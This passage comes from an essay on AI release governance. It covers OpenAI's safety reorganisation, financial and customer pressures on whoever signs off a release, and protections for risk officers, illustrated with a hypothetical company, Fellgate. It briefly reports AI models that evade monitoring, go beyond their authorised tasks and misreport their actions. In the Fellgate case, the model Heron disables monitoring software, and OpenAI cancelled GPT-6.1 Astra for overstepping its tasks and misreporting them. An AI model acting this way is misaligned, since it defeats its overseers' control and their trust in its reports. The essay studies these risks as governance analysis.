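Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle areas such as biological and cyber risk, but accounts differ on whether OpenAI still has a Preparedness team. For a release decision, that matters less than whether somebody still combines the findings from each field. The Next Web concluded that no single team now had an overview of all the risks. By OpenAI's account, the head of safety supervises the research leaders for each field and so might have that overview, and the Safety Advisory Group should still receive the reports.

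Combining the findings matters because the risks overlap. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model with strong hacking skills that can work independently for long periods could get around the company's monitoring, and so undermine its control of every other risk. At Fellgate, the biology lead might approve Heron because the monitoring catches most attackers, without knowing that the cybersecurity lead had just watched Heron disable similar software.

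There is no public evidence that the reorganisation has led OpenAI to approve a dangerous release. OpenAI slowed one Astra model and cancelled another within two months of the reorganisation. Specialists who work alongside the people building a model may also notice problems sooner. But the reorganisation did not require OpenAI to change Appendix B, its published procedure for approving releases, so someone who read only that procedure would not know about the reorganisation.

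### Money and customers

Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. That figure is an upper estimate, and much of the spending is spread over future years, but even a small part of it would be a large fixed cost. If Fellgate owes $1 billion a month for computers, it has to pay whether or not Heron is on sale.

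Anthropic and OpenAI both held models back in 2026 while preparing to sell shares to the public, so Rosenbacke and colleagues go too far in arguing that the capital behind these agreements will prevent AI companies from slowing down. Fixed costs probably affect how long a company can wait more than whether it can wait at all.

Owning shares can give the people who sign a financial reason to approve a release. Suppose Fellgate is worth $200 billion and its risk officer owns 0.1% of it, or $200 million. If delaying Heron would lower the share price by 3%, the officer would lose $6 million by refusing to sign, while the biologist, who has $2 million in shares, would lose $60,000.

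Owning shares should also give an executive a reason to fear a disaster, but it doesn't make them as cautious as the public would want. Most risk officers presumably care about more than money, but one who didn't would launch Heron unless the chance of a disaster was above 3%, even if a disaster would make the shares worthless. Almost everyone else would find even a 1% chance of a biological attack intolerable.

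A stock market listing would probably increase the pressure, because the officer could see how a delay affected the share price the same day, and shares would be easier to sell. The pressure would also affect advisers and ordinary staff. OpenAI's employees were about to sell shares when they sided with their dismissed chief executive in November 2023.

Customers can also weaken safeguards after a release has been approved. Karnofsky says that Anthropic's filters sometimes block harmless work, and that customers then complain and some ask for exemptions. If Fellgate's largest customer threatens to move to a competitor unless it gets an exemption, whoever decides the request may think it reasonable to grant one. After fifty exemptions, the safeguards might be much weaker than those the risk officer approved, even though nobody has changed the framework or signed a new release.

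### When caution pays

Commercial pressure does not always override a safety policy. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's policy led it to build much stronger protection against jailbreaks for some dangerous uses than it otherwise would have. This took work from many departments with other priorities, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with people across the company to coordinate it. Karnofsky had helped run the policy, and he was unsure whether the result was worth the effort. Still, his account is good evidence that a written rule can get a company to do demanding safety work, at least when the goal is achievable.

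Caution can also be good for business. A bank won't want a model that goes beyond its authorised tasks and then misreports what it did. OpenAI gave these faults as its reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. Releasing it might have hurt OpenAI more through lost trust than the delay did through lost sales. Governments can cut a company off from its customers, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed.

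Legal liability could have a similar effect, particularly after a company goes public. If Fellgate told investors that its safety process was rigorous and then overruled its own committee, shareholders could sue and use the committee's written objection as evidence. That risk might make the chief executive take such an objection more seriously. This is a prediction, because the leading AI developers have not yet faced such a case over a release decision.

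These incentives work best when the harm falls on customers, appears quickly and is easy to trace to the model, which would probably not be true of a biological attack using Heron. A competitor could also sell a less restricted model to the same customers in the meantime.

Reputation is a stronger check when the company has made a clear promise. GovAI argues that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn more scrutiny under Anthropic's old pause commitment than under the new policy. Anthropic could now conclude in a published Risk Report that the risk is unacceptably high but still justify the release, and GovAI doubts that this would provoke the same reaction.

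### Matching protections to pressures

The protections in this table address different pressures. The matches between them are mostly inferred from how each pressure works, because there is little evidence from AI companies about any of the protections.

| Protection | Pressure it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term, with removal only by the board | Replacing an officer who refuses to sign | Reassigning the officer's staff |
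| Pay that does not depend on launches or the share price | The signatory's financial interest | The stakes of the chief executive and directors |
| Public notice before a rule changes | Rewriting the rule to suit a launch | A company willing to wait out the notice period |
| No release without a signature | Launch dates and rivals' releases | Pressure to find that the model is below the threshold |

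Public notice has the best direct support. After Anthropic published a report on its safeguards in 2025, Karnofsky often heard colleagues point out, when they were considering a change, that they would have to explain it in the next update. But Anthropic's policy lets it publish amendments on the day they take effect. If Fellgate had to give sixty days' notice before weakening its framework, it could not do so the day before a launch, but it could still strengthen its rules immediately.

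Requiring a signature puts the burden on the people who want the launch, and a rival's release would not remove that burden. But Karnofsky's account of the old policy suggests that if crossing a threshold automatically stops a release, people will try hard to show that the model has not crossed it. The rule therefore needs testers who do not report to anyone responsible for the launch.

The evidence for separate pay is indirect. Anthropic bans outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, which suggests it thinks such interests could affect their judgement. If it extended the ban to its Responsible Scaling Officer, it might struggle to recruit someone senior without offering shares.

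A fixed term would help an officer who refuses to sign, but only if the chief executive does not control reappointment. OpenAI's chief executive controls reappointment to its Safety Advisory Group. A fixed term would not prevent a reorganisation like the one at OpenAI. To prevent that, Fellgate's board would also have to protect the officer's budget and testing staff, and require board approval for any plan to move them.

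These protections would do little about Fellgate's computing bills, which are best dealt with before the company signs the contracts. If Fellgate's risk officer reviewed major contracts, as Anthropic's RSO does, the officer could also ask how many months the company could keep paying what it owed without a new model. If the answer was less than one, the board would have known long before Heron existed that it could not afford the delay its safety committee now wants.
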